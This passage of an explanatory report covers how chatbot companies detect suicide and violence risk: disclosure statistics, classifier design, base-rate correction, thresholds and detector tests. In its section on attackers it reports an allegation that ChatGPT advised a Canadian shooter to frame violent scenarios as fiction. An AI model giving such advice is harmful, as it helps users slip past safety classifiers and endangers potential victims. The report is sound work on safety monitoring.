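Now suppose users become more candid and the propensity rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The detector flags 3,697 people, an increase of 32%, although nobody is in more danger. The company would get the same total if candour had not changed but the number of people with suicidal thoughts had risen to 15,000. OpenAI lists changes in its users' behaviour as one reason its estimates may shift.

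### From a disclosure to a probability of harm

A company also needs to know how likely harm is once someone has disclosed. Let p be the share of users who will go on to harm themselves or someone else within some period, dH the probability that one of these people discloses, and dN the probability that anyone else does. Among N users, N·p·dH disclose and go on to harm, while N·(1 − p)·dN disclose and do not. Dividing the first number by the sum of both gives Bayes' rule for this case:

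P(harm | disclosure) = p·dH / (p·dH + (1 − p)·dN)

The same result is easier to read as odds:

odds of harm after a disclosure = p / (1 − p) × dH / dN

The first factor is the odds of harm before any disclosure. The second, dH/dN, is how many times likelier someone who will go on to harm is to disclose than someone who won't. If a new listener doubles both dH and dN, the company receives twice as many disclosures, and the odds of harm given a disclosure stay the same. If only dN doubles, those odds halve.

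The table shows three hypothetical cases for a million people, 1,000 of whom will go on to cause harm (p = 0.001). Each case assumes that the company detects every disclosure.

| | Human listener | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dH | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| dN | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| dH/dN | 30 | 15 | 40 |
| True cases who disclose | 300 | 450 | 600 |
| Others who disclose | 9,990 | 29,970 | 14,985 |
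| All disclosures | 10,290 | 30,420 | 15,585 |
| Share of disclosures followed by harm | 2.9% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| True cases who stay silent | 700 | 550 | 400 |

People are more candid with both machines than with the human listener. Compared with a disclosure to the human listener, a disclosure to Machine A is about half as likely to come from someone who will harm somebody, and a disclosure to Machine B is more likely to. Machine A picks up 150 more true cases than the human listener, but also 19,980 more disclosures from people who will harm nobody. Reviewers must therefore assess 68 people for each true case with Machine A, compared with 34 with the human listener and 26 with Machine B.

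Whether Machine A is an improvement therefore depends on who handles the disclosures. If a team can assess only 10,290 people and picks them at random, it will reach about 152 of Machine A's true cases, half as many as it would have found through the human listener. With Machine B, it would reach about 396. A team that can pick out the gravest disclosures will reach more true cases, and a chatbot that changes its own reply can respond to all 30,420 people.

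False alarms narrow the gap between the two machines' ratios. If a detector catches 90% of disclosures and wrongly flags 1% of users who made none, the ratio for flagged users falls from 40 to 23 with Machine B and from 15 to 11 with Machine A.

Which machine a real chatbot resembles depends on who was holding back before. dN is the share of people not in danger who have suicidal thoughts, multiplied by their willingness to mention them. If 5% have such thoughts, the human listener's dN of 0.01 means that a fifth of them speak up, compared with 30% of the people in danger. If everyone with suicidal thoughts then became fully candid, all 1,000 people in danger would be among 50,950 disclosures, so the share of true cases would fall from 2.9% to 2.0%. But if only 10% of the people in danger had been telling the human listener, the starting figure would have been 1.0%, and full candour would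 have doubled it. Full candour therefore makes a disclosure more informative only if the people in danger had been more secretive than others with suicidal thoughts.

### What people disclosed before a suicide

Studies that follow people after they have been asked about suicidal thoughts give rough real-world values for dH and dN. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 of them. Of the people who later died by suicide, 41% had expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 14% of the others. The ratio is about 2.9, far below the 15 to 40 in the hypothetical cases. At that ratio, with p at 0.001, harm would follow only 0.3% of disclosures.

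Part of the reason is that most of the studies counted any expression of suicidal thoughts, often years before the death, and such thoughts come and go. Suicide plans were a stronger sign, with an odds ratio of 8.5 compared with 3.2 for unspecified thoughts, though only four studies looked at plans. The ratio dH/dN is always smaller than the odds ratio when disclosure is a sign of danger, so even for stated plans it was well below 30 on average. A recent, detailed statement to a chatbot might be a stronger sign, but these studies give no reason to assume so. Their odds ratios also ranged from 0.28 to 81.

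McHugh and colleagues also found that, among psychiatric patients, 46% of those who died by suicide had expressed suicidal thoughts, compared with 19% of other patients, a ratio of 2.4. Outside psychiatric settings, the shares were 22% and 4%, a ratio of 5.5. Both groups expressed suicidal thoughts more often in psychiatric settings, and the ratio was lower, as with Machine A. However, psychiatric patients also have more suicidal thoughts to express, so candour may explain little of the difference.

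Yet 3.9% of the psychiatric patients who expressed suicidal thoughts later died by suicide, compared with 0.3% of the people elsewhere who expressed them. Disclosure was less useful for telling which patients were at higher risk, but patients' underlying risk was so much higher that a disclosure was 13 times as likely to precede a death. A public chatbot serves both populations. If psychiatric patients made up a tenth of its users and had 20 times the risk of the rest, the ratio across all users would be about 7, higher than in either group alone, because users who disclosed suicidal thoughts would also be more likely to be patients.

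Other researchers start from deaths and look back, so they can measure dH but not dN. Pompili, Belvederi Murri and colleagues (2016) pooled 36 studies of 14,601 suicides in *The communication of suicidal intentions* and estimated that 44.5% of those who died had communicated their intention. They thought this was probably an underestimate because of how the studies defined communication.

The American figure is less than half as high. Fowler, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, report on suicides in 2023 from a national system that combines death certificates, coroners' records and police reports. Investigators knew something about the circumstances of 38,329 of these deaths, and in 20.8% of those the person had disclosed an intention to die. The table shows whom they told, which in some cases was more than one person.

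| Who was told | Share of people who disclosed |
|---|---|
| Current or former partner | 37.8% |
| Other family member | 37.3% |
| Friend or colleague | 13.9% |
| Health care worker | 5.4% |
| Social media or other electronic means | 4.7% |
| Neighbour | 1.9% |
| Someone else | 9.1% |
| Unknown | 7.8% |

Only 428 of the 38,329 people (1.1%) were known to have told a health care worker, although 22.3% were in treatment for a mental health or substance use problem. Some patients probably told a clinician something that never reached the coroner or the police.

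Definitions explain part of the gap between 44.5% and 20.8%. *Decoding Suicide Decedent Profiles and Signs of Suicidal Intent* (Xiao, Bi and colleagues, 2024) used the same American system, which counts only disclosures within about a month of death and records "no" when nobody knew whether there had been one. The paper sorted 306,800 suicides into five groups. In the group with both mental health and substance problems, 29.4% had recently disclosed their intention. In the largest group, where physical illness was relatively common and known mental illness was rare, 14.4% had done so. Members of that group may have been more secretive, or investigators may have learned less about them. Age made less difference, at least among older people. *Intent disclosure in late-life suicide* (Choi and Marti, 2022) found rates between 18.7% and 22.0% in three age bands from 65 upwards.

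The rate can differ much more from place to place. *Transcultural differences in suicide attempts among children and adolescents* reports on 148 young people who had attempted suicide. Before the attempt, 93.3% of the locals in Vienna had told someone about their suicidal thoughts, compared with 34.6% of those in Istanbul. Information was missing for about 40% of the full sample, but a gap this wide suggests a worldwide service cannot assume a single value of dH.

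Hallford and colleagues found a lower disclosure rate among people who had died, which suggests that the people in most danger are the most secretive, but this remains unclear. Healthed reports their estimate that 38% of people with suicidal thoughts or behaviours in the past month had told anyone, well above the American figure of 20.8% for the month before death. The difference may not be real, because living people can report their own disclosures, while investigators of a death rely on what family and friends remember and are willing to say. If it is real, the people in most danger have the most left to disclose, and a chatbot that wins their confidence would resemble Machine B.

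### What attackers disclosed

Researchers who study attacks use "leakage" to mean telling a third party about an intention to do harm. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) examined 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States between 1966 and 2019, and found that 79 of them (46.5%) had leaked their intentions. Only 35 had mentioned a shooting, and the other 44 had threatened violence in general. About two-thirds had done so in person. They most often told a colleague or boss (15 people) or a wife or girlfriend (14), and only three told a mental health professional.

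Shooters who had received counselling had seven times the odds of leaking, and those who had been suicidal beforehand had 3.7 times the odds. Peterson and colleagues interpret this leaking as a cry for help. If they are right, some people who plan violence might confide in a chatbot for the same reasons suicidal people do. Shooters whose crimes involved psychosis were less likely to leak.

The study has no comparison group of people who threatened violence but never attacked anyone, so it can't be used to estimate dN. For such a rare crime, dN matters most. Suppose 100 of 100 million users will carry out a mass shooting, 46.5% of them tell the chatbot, and one in 1,000 other users expresses a violent intention. An attacker would be 465 times as likely as another user to disclose, but the company would receive about 100,000 disclosures, and only about one in 2,150 would come from a future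 attacker.

A wider definition of leakage would flag more attackers, but also many more people who are not attackers. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* distinguishes leakage from "leaking", which also covers preparations and an interest in earlier offences. Chat logs contain plenty of such material, much of it from students, novelists and people who follow true crime.

Neither number can be estimated from individual cases, because these come to light only after harm has occurred. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) mentions chats linked to a mass shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), a magazine article that did not describe its sources alleged that ChatGPT had advised the Canadian attacker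 to present violent scenarios as fiction. A classifier that gives less weight to fiction may rate a user who does this as harmless, even if the user reveals a great deal.

Successful help also distorts these studies. In the human-listener case, 300 of the 1,000 people in danger disclose. If help saves half of those 300, then 850 people go on to harm, including 150 who disclosed. A researcher looking back would estimate dH at 18% instead of 30%, and the ratio at 17 instead of 30. Disclosure would look like a poorer warning sign because people had acted on it. Peterson's sample has the same problem because it contains only completed attacks, which leaves out shootings that someone prevented after a threat.

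### Mild and grave disclosures

If people become more candid, the extra disclosures might be mostly of mild thoughts, mostly of plans, or spread across all levels of severity. In an imagined population of a million people, 40,000 have passive suicidal thoughts, 8,000 have active thoughts without a plan, and 2,000 have a plan. The table shows how many of them disclose under four hypothetical patterns.

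| | Passive thoughts | Active thoughts | Plan | Plans as a share of disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human listener | 4,000 | 1,600 | 600 | 9.7% |
| Machine that adds mostly mild cases | 12,000 | 2,400 | 700 | 4.6% |
| Machine that adds mostly grave cases | 4,800 | 2,800 | 1,200 | 13.6% |
| Machine that doubles every level | 8,000 | 3,200 | 1,200 | 9.7% |

All three machines receive more disclosures of plans than the human listener does, even the one whose average disclosure is much milder. A company that tracked only the average could conclude that its users were in less danger even as more people with a plan needed a response. The last two machines receive the same number of disclosures with a plan, but one of them also receives 3,600 more without one. Separate counts for each level would show both the increase in plans and the difference in other disclosures.

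Candour can also change what the same person admits to, which is how Ellen's clinic form and her chat log differ. *Initial Suicide-Related Disclosure Characteristics, Motivations, and Outcomes Based on Sexual Orientation* included people in its "suicidal ideation disclosure group" if they mentioned only thoughts the first time they told anyone, even if they were concealing a plan or an attempt. Suppose that, besides the 600 people who tell the human listener about a plan, another 400 with a plan admit only to thoughts. About one in 15 of the 6,000 seemingly milder disclosures then conceals a plan. If these 400 tell a chatbot everything, the number of disclosed plans rises to 1,000 and the milder disclosures become safer to treat as mild.

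The evidence doesn't show which pattern is most common. People who had told nobody were less distressed, which suggests that a chatbot would add mostly mild cases, and the results of Lucas and colleagues weakly support this. But people who died were less likely to have disclosed, which suggests that grave cases are hidden too. Both could be true, since a chatbot might hear from many people with passing thoughts and a few who have a plan and have told no one.

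### What silence means

When people disclose more, those who say nothing are on average safer. The probability of harm after silence is:

P(harm | silence) = p·(1 − dH) / (p·(1 − dH) + (1 − p)·(1 − dN))

Overall, 10 in every 10,000 people will go on to cause harm. Among those who disclose nothing, the rate per 10,000 is 7.1 with the human listener, 5.7 with Machine A and 4.1 with Machine B. Silence therefore lowers the estimated risk more with Machine A than with the human listener, even though a disclosure to Machine A raises it less.

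The figures from McHugh's team follow the same pattern. Among psychiatric patients, 54% of those who later died by suicide had expressed no suicidal thoughts, compared with 81% of the others, a ratio of two-thirds. Outside psychiatric settings, where fewer people disclosed such thoughts, the figures were 78% and 96%, a ratio of about four-fifths. Silence was therefore only mildly reassuring in either setting. Some of the people who died may have developed suicidal thoughts only after researchers or clinicians recorded their state.

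Silence about suicidal thoughts in a chatbot log is weaker evidence still, because usually nobody asked about them. A user who only wanted help with a spreadsheet has not denied having such thoughts. Silence may also be less informative among people like those in Xiao's largest group, who rarely disclosed suicidal thoughts even shortly before they died.

### Quantities nobody has measured for chatbots

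No published study gives dH or dN for a chatbot. American death records don't identify people who disclosed suicidal thoughts to one, and OpenAI's prevalence estimates don't include what later happened to the users. According to Heo and colleagues, even the share of people who would turn to a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was unknown when they began their small survey in 2026.

It is also unknown how many people who confide in a chatbot have already told a person, which determines how much a company's response can add. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that 19.2% of Americans in a national sample of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and that most of them had told nobody they used it for this. They may still have told someone about the problem itself, since young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a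 physician were more likely to use a chatbot. In a British survey, *Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use*, mental health patients who went online about suicide were more likely than other patients to have told someone about their thoughts. But these patients volunteered for the study, so they may have been unusually open, and two earlier studies of young people who went online for help found the opposite.

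A company could estimate dH and dN without following millions of users for years. With families' consent, researchers could compare the conversations of users who died by suicide with those of a random sample of living users over periods of the same length. Reviewers would rate both sets without knowing which users had died. Suppose 80 of 200 users who died had disclosed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot in their last month, and 200 of 10,000 living users had done so in a one-month period. Then dH would be 0.40, dN would be 0.02, and their ratio would be 20.

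The researchers would need p for the same month to turn that ratio into a probability. The American suicide rate in 2023 was 14.7 per 100,000 people, or about 1.2 per 100,000 in an average month. If the chatbot's users had the same rate, about one in 4,100 people who disclosed suicidal thoughts in a given month would die by suicide that month. Far more would attempt suicide or need help, and researchers could not count them by studying deaths.

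## Setting and testing risk classifiers

The classifier that first screens a company's conversations usually learned from examples that somebody else chose and labelled. The people in those examples were often talking to a different listener than the company's users are.

### How a conversation classifier is built

Developers begin with a taxonomy, a written guide to what counts as a sign of risk. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) uses four levels adapted from the Columbia scale. The lowest covers posts that only mention suicide, such as a worried message about a friend. The second covers passive suicidal thoughts, the third covers thoughts of a method or access to one, and the highest covers an attempt or an immediate plan.

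Clinicians or other annotators then label examples using the taxonomy. Developers either train a program on the labels or put the definitions into a prompt for a language model. The company sets a threshold on the resulting classifier's scores. *FlexGuard*, a 2026 moderation system for harmful content in general, including violence, divides its scores into five levels of risk. Services with different rules can therefore choose different thresholds on the same scale.

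Many systems use two classifiers in sequence. In the Ash app, a fast program flags anything that might concern suicide or self-harm, and a slower language model checks what was flagged. If the first stage catches 98% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of everything else, then at a base rate of 0.15%, only 7% of its flags would be true cases. If the second stage keeps 95% of those true cases and discards 95% of the false alarms, precision rises to 58%, while overall sensitivity falls from 98% to 93%. The second stage is harder to get right because the false alarms that reach it already look like true cases.

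*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose decisions are easier to trace. A language model answers factual questions about a conversation, such as whether the user mentioned a lethal method. Fixed rules, finalised by two trainee clinical psychologists, then turn the answers into a verdict. A reviewer can see which answer led to a false alarm, but the rules can't correct a wrong answer from the model.

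### Examples from other settings

A classifier trained on data from one setting may rely on features that are missing in another. Someone who calls a crisis line has already decided to talk about a crisis. A forum post often tells a whole story at once, and clinic notes are mostly in the clinician's words. A chatbot user may mention wanting to die in a single sentence between two questions about a tax return.

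Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, trained classifiers on a collection of social media posts and tested them on other posts from Reddit and Twitter. They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the three models they could test independently, AUC fell from about 0.98 on the original collection to between 0.64 and 0.69 on Reddit and about 0.60 on Twitter.

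The scores also became badly calibrated. Adjusting them to fit each platform removed 88% of the calibration error but did not improve the classifiers' ability to tell cases from non-cases. Retraining on examples from the target platform (625 from Reddit or 286 from Twitter) raised AUC by an average of 0.22.

Differences in language explain only part of the drop. The training posts had mental health labels, while the test posts had emotion labels that the researchers converted to mental health labels, counting anger as stress, for example. The local examples may have helped partly by teaching the classifiers this different labelling scheme. The training posts were also six to nine times as long as the test posts. A change of platform does not always ruin a classifier, however. *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022) compared the same people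 on both platforms and found that they disclosed different things on each, but that models gave similar estimates of their mental health.

Labels that don't match the condition may do more damage. *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025) describes models trained on indirect signs of a diagnosis on social media. They performed well on similar data but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed.

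Real chatbot conversations are private, so developers often test classifiers on simulated ones. But simulated users may be more candid than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users disclosed more about their relationships, past actions and plans, and wrote longer messages with fewer mistakes. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that their emotional tone also changed less over a conversation than real users' did. A classifier tested on simulated users will probably seem more sensitive than it is with people who only hint at risk.

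Public test sets don't make up for this. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found 73 queries about suicidal thoughts in a collection of health benchmarks, of which 62 came from forum narratives and only nine from conversational tests.

### Correcting for a different base rate

Training data usually contain a much higher share of cases than real traffic does, since a program would learn little from one or two cases per thousand conversations. A classifier calibrated on such data gives probabilities that are too high for real traffic. If only the base rate differs, a simple formula corrects them:

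new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

The prior odds are the odds that a conversation is a case before anyone reads it. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated on data in which 10% of conversations are cases, and it scores a conversation at 0.50. In the service using it, 0.15% of conversations are cases.

- The old odds are 0.50 / 0.50 = 1.
- The old prior odds are 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111.
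- The new prior odds are 0.0015 / 0.9985 = 0.0015.
- The new odds are 1 × 0.0015 / 0.111 = 0.0135.
- The new probability is 0.0135 / 1.0135 = 1.3%.

A conversation that looked as likely as not to be a case therefore has about one chance in 75 of being one. Higher scores shrink too:

| Score calibrated at a 10% base rate | Probability at a 0.15% base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3% |
| 0.90 | 11% |
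| 0.99 | 57% |
| 0.999 | 93% |

The correction leaves the conversations in the same order, so it makes the probabilities more accurate without making the classifier any better at separating cases from non-cases.

### How greater candour breaks the correction

The formula, again Bayes' rule, replaces the base rate but keeps the classifier's estimate of how many times more likely a case is than a non-case to produce the text. This is valid only if cases and non-cases still talk as they did in the training data.

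Suppose a classifier was trained to detect suicide plans from messages to a clinic where 10% of patients had one. In those messages, 45% of patients with a plan wrote something like "I can't keep going", as did 5% of the others. The phrase was nine times as common among patients with a plan, which gives a score of 50%. On a chatbot where 0.15% of users have a plan, the same ratio gives 1.3%.

But people may tell the chatbot more than they told the clinic. If 60% of users with a plan and 20% of the others write the phrase, it is only three times as common among users with a plan, and the true probability is 0.45%. If 90% of users with a plan write it, and still 5% of the others, the true probability is 2.6%. Greater candour could therefore make the corrected figure three times the true probability or half of it. The company can't tell from the formula which has happened, so it needs new labels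 from its own conversations.

Labelling a simple random sample is inefficient, because 10,000 conversations at this base rate would contain only about 15 cases. Reviewers can instead read a larger share of the high-scoring conversations and weight the results. Suppose a service has a million conversations in a week, of which 2,000 score above its threshold. Clinicians read 500 of those and find 100 cases, which implies 400 cases among the flagged conversations and a precision of 20%. They also read 5,000 of the other 998,000 and find two, which implies about 400 missed cases and a sensitivity of 50%.

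The precision estimate is fairly reliable, but the sensitivity estimate depends on two conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed cases runs from about 50 to 1,400, so sensitivity could be from about 22% to 89%. A company has to read far more conversations to estimate how many cases it misses than to estimate how many of its alarms are false.

### Thresholds for different responses

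A threshold should reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a conversation is a case, C_FP the cost of acting on a non-case and C_FN the cost of failing to act on a case. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is better when:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

C_FN is the harm that this response would have prevented, which is usually much less than the whole harm of a death. A gentler reply may prevent little harm, but it also does little if it is unnecessary. Sending police may prevent more, but a needless visit can be frightening, expose private information or lead to an arrest. The table uses invented values for these harms, in a common unit. Its last column gives the score equivalent to each threshold on the classifier calibrated at a 10% base rate, if the correction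 holds.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed case | Act when p exceeds | Equivalent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply | 1 | 199 | 0.5% | 0.27 |
| Human review | 20 | 380 | 5% | 0.80 |
| Police referral | 3,000 | 2,000 | 60% | 0.991 |

The conversation that scored 0.50 has a probability of 1.3%, so it should receive a gentler reply but neither of the other responses. A company that used one threshold for all three responses would have to either withhold gentler replies from people who might need them or send police to people who almost certainly don't need them.

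Correct decisions usually have a cost too. If a police visit has a cost even when the person is in danger, the company should subtract it from C_FN in the formula. A cost of 500 raises the threshold for a referral from 60% to 67%. At a cost of 2,000, a referral is never worthwhile, because the visit does as much harm as it prevents.

The threshold can also depend on how much time reviewers have. Stamatis and colleagues checked Ash's safety classifier by running a separate language model, the judge, four times on each session. In September 2025, clinicians read every session that the judge flagged at least once and the classifier had missed. They found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of 276. The clinicians couldn't keep up with the false alarms, so from December they read only sessions with at least three flags, and found neither in 33 of 68. If users become more candid, a fixed threshold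 will send reviewers more conversations. A company that responds by raising the threshold may miss more true cases even though its reviewers are as busy as before.

### How far clinicians agree

A classifier's measured accuracy also depends on whose labels researchers treat as correct. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when rating the chatbot's replies, but that figure includes agreement by chance. If each clinician approved half the replies, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the observed rate would be about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. If each approved 80% of the replies, chance alone would produce 68% agreement, and the observed rate would be between a tenth and three-tenths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

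In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 language model replies to invented mental health messages. Reliability ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Interviews suggested that the disagreement came from different priorities rather than carelessness. One put safety first, another put keeping the person engaged first, and the third gave more weight to culture, so averaging their ratings would produce a standard that none of them held.

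In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), clinicians' ratings of concerning chatbot behaviour correlated more closely with an automated judge's ratings (0.49) than with each other's (0.41). This is weak evidence that the judge was right, because the clinicians agreed so little with each other.

Clinicians tend to agree more about what a user has disclosed. Three psychiatrists who rated 20 posts for Krishnan and colleagues never differed by more than one level of severity. The two trainees who labelled messages for Lyu and colleagues gave the same severity to 59 of 94 and were within one level on 89. A one-level difference can still matter, because it may decide whether a conversation gets a supportive reply or an urgent review.

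### Tests of suicide and violence detectors

Three studies report the sensitivity and specificity of recent detectors. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter from the health company Verily with general moderation tools from OpenAI and NVIDIA. One test set had 1,800 simulated messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, psychosis and violence, and the other had 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA dataset. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector from the company Sword Health on 400 simulated conversations, which clinicians labelled as safe, self-harm or harm to others. Stamatis's team compared the Ash judge with clinicians' labels for 600 real sessions.

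Most of the researchers who ran the first two tests worked for the companies whose detectors they tested. The last column of the table shows the precision each detector would have at a base rate of 0.15% if its error rates stayed the same.

| Detector | Test material | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision at 0.15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | Simulated messages | 99.0% | 99.2% | 16% |
| Verily | NVIDIA dataset | 98.2% | 85.9% | 1.0% |
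| OpenAI moderation | Simulated messages | 41.9% | 99.9% | 39% |
| OpenAI moderation | NVIDIA dataset | 88.2% | 89.9% | 1.3% |
| NVIDIA | Simulated messages | 75.9% | 75.6% | 0.5% |
| NVIDIA | NVIDIA dataset | 90.7% | 88.6% | 1.2% |
| Sword Health | Simulated conversations | 92% | 85% | 0.9% |
| Ash judge | Real sessions | 100% | 99.2% | 15% |

Specificity affects the last column most. Verily's filter missed almost no crises in either dataset, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% on the simulated set to 14.1% on the NVIDIA set. The harmless messages in the simulated set were about topics such as appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell from a crisis, while those in the NVIDIA set came from a collection on suicide and self-harm. Ordinary chatbot traffic contains many easy messages, so precision in practice could be well above 1%.

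About 91% of Verily's simulated crisis messages were explicit, so the sensitivity figures show little about users who only hint at a crisis. OpenAI's tool did badly on these messages partly because they included kinds of crisis, such as neglect, that it wasn't built to detect.

The Ash result comes from real users, but it is based on six cases, and the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity is 54% to 100%. The judge also flagged five sessions in which clinicians found nothing, so six of its 11 flags were correct, a precision of 55%. This is far above the 15% in the table because the base rate among Ash sessions was 1%.

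The judge also found cases that Ash's own safety classifier had missed. Across 20,000 sessions, the classifier caught 456 of the sessions that the judge flagged, and clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of the flagged sessions it missed. Even if all 456 were true cases, the classifier caught at most 85% of the cases in these sessions. The chatbot itself supplied crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed sessions, so users usually got some help even when the classifier failed to flag them.

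Detectors are less reliable for violence. Sword Health's detector had a sensitivity of 92% and a precision of 84% for harm to others when Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as dangerous if at least one clinician did. When they required a majority of clinicians, precision fell to 55%, while the results for self-harm barely changed. The 84% also depends on threats being common in the test conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a real threat, precision would be about 1.3%, given the detector's 93% specificity for harm to others.

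In 55% of the dangerous conversations, the detector first raised an alarm at the same turn as the clinicians, and in 21% it did so two or more turns later. A test that only checks whether the detector ever flagged a conversation would count both as successes.

Krishnan's team tested whether OpenAI's moderation tool could sort 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide into four levels of severity. The tool's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 0.86 for separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones. But 335 of the posts belonged to the higher levels, so a program that put every post there would have scored 0.79. Averaged over all four levels, the tool scored only 0.40, mainly because it put too many posts in the most severe level. A language model with clinical definitions in its prompt scored 0.56. One psychiatrist both wrote that prompt and labelled the posts,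 which may have helped the model match the labels.

### Detecting a sign and predicting an act

These tests measure whether a detector's labels match people's judgments of what someone wrote, not whether the writer went on to hurt anyone. Suppose that a detector assigns a 95% probability that a user has described a suicide plan, and that 1% of people who write such descriptions attempt suicide in the following week. The probability of an attempt that week is then about 1%. A company that treated 0.95 as the probability of an attempt would overestimate it about a hundredfold.

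A gentler reply can help someone who describes a plan whether or not they would have acted on it, so its threshold should apply to the probability that the sign is present. A police referral is usually justified by what the person might do next, so the 60% threshold in the cost table should apply to the probability of an act, which is far harder to estimate.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. Together the studies covered 35 million records and 249,000 events. Most of the algorithms used health records or insurance data.

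| Outcome and study design | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort studies | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort studies | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control studies | 82% | 91% | 16% |

Cohort studies follow a group of people and record who comes to harm. Case-control studies start with people who have come to harm and choose others to compare them with, which can make a predictor look better than it is. In the cohort studies, the algorithms gave a low-risk rating to more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires and are too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who should get treatment.

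These precision figures come mostly from patient groups, where suicide and self-harm are relatively common. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year. A flag ten times as common among those who die by suicide as among everyone else would be slightly better than the pooled results, but only one flagged person in 1,000 would die by suicide that year. To reach the 60% threshold, the flag would have to be about 15,000 times as common among those who die, far beyond any pooled result. A referral based on a predicted death would therefore need more specific evidence than a score.

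Other reviews look more encouraging. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, meaning an algorithm would rank a random adolescent who attempted suicide as higher risk than a random one who didn't 84% of the time. But AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so when attempts are rare, a predictor with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms.

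No one knows whether chat logs would predict better than health records. Comparing users who died with living users, as proposed earlier, would help answer this question.

### Alerts in American schools

American schools have used AI for years to look for signs of danger in students' writing. Lurye (2025) used public records to analyse alerts from Gaggle, a program that monitors school accounts, for the Associated Press report *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. The Lawrence, Kansas, school district received more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 set off by homework. They also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

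Those figures suggest a precision of little more than a third, even if all the remaining alerts were worthwhile. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says that trained staff remove false positives before alerting a school. If so, the software's precision before that review was lower still. Nobody knows its sensitivity, because the alerts don't show which students in danger went unnoticed. The program also scans for nudity and other problems, so the count does not measure how well it detects suicide or violence.

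In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. Hospitalisation reflects what officials decided at the time, so this doesn't mean that one alert in seven was correct. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember being hospitalised as traumatic.

A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee spent a night in jail after she made an offensive joke in a school chat about killing Mexicans. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police. This in effect sets a very low threshold for the most severe response. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a "teachable moment". The same alert would have done much less harm if it had led to a conversation with a teacher.

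### Whether to favour recall or precision

Supporters of high recall point out that a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in minutes, but nobody can help a person whose conversation was never flagged. OpenAI similarly says that it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of rare conversations. Stamatis's team chose a setting that favours recall because clinicians check the flags afterwards. Low precision can also be acceptable when the response is cheap. Spittal's team cites a simulation in which contacting and following up people at risk could be cost-effective with a test that caught only 17% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of everyone else.

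The case for precision is that false alarms use up the help that true cases need. Reviewers who spend the day on wrongly flagged homework and song lyrics have less time for someone with a plan. Krishnan's team warns that treating every disclosure as an emergency would exhaust crisis services and escalate cases that need only support. When a false alarm leads to involuntary hospitalisation or a police visit, most of the harm falls on the person wrongly flagged and can't be undone by an apology.

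Both sides have reason to favour recall when the system only changes its reply and precision when it calls the police. They disagree most about crisis messages, which companies often treat as harmless even when they are unnecessary. One participant in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* became frustrated because the AI "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling one. That could mean the message failed or that the crisis had eased.

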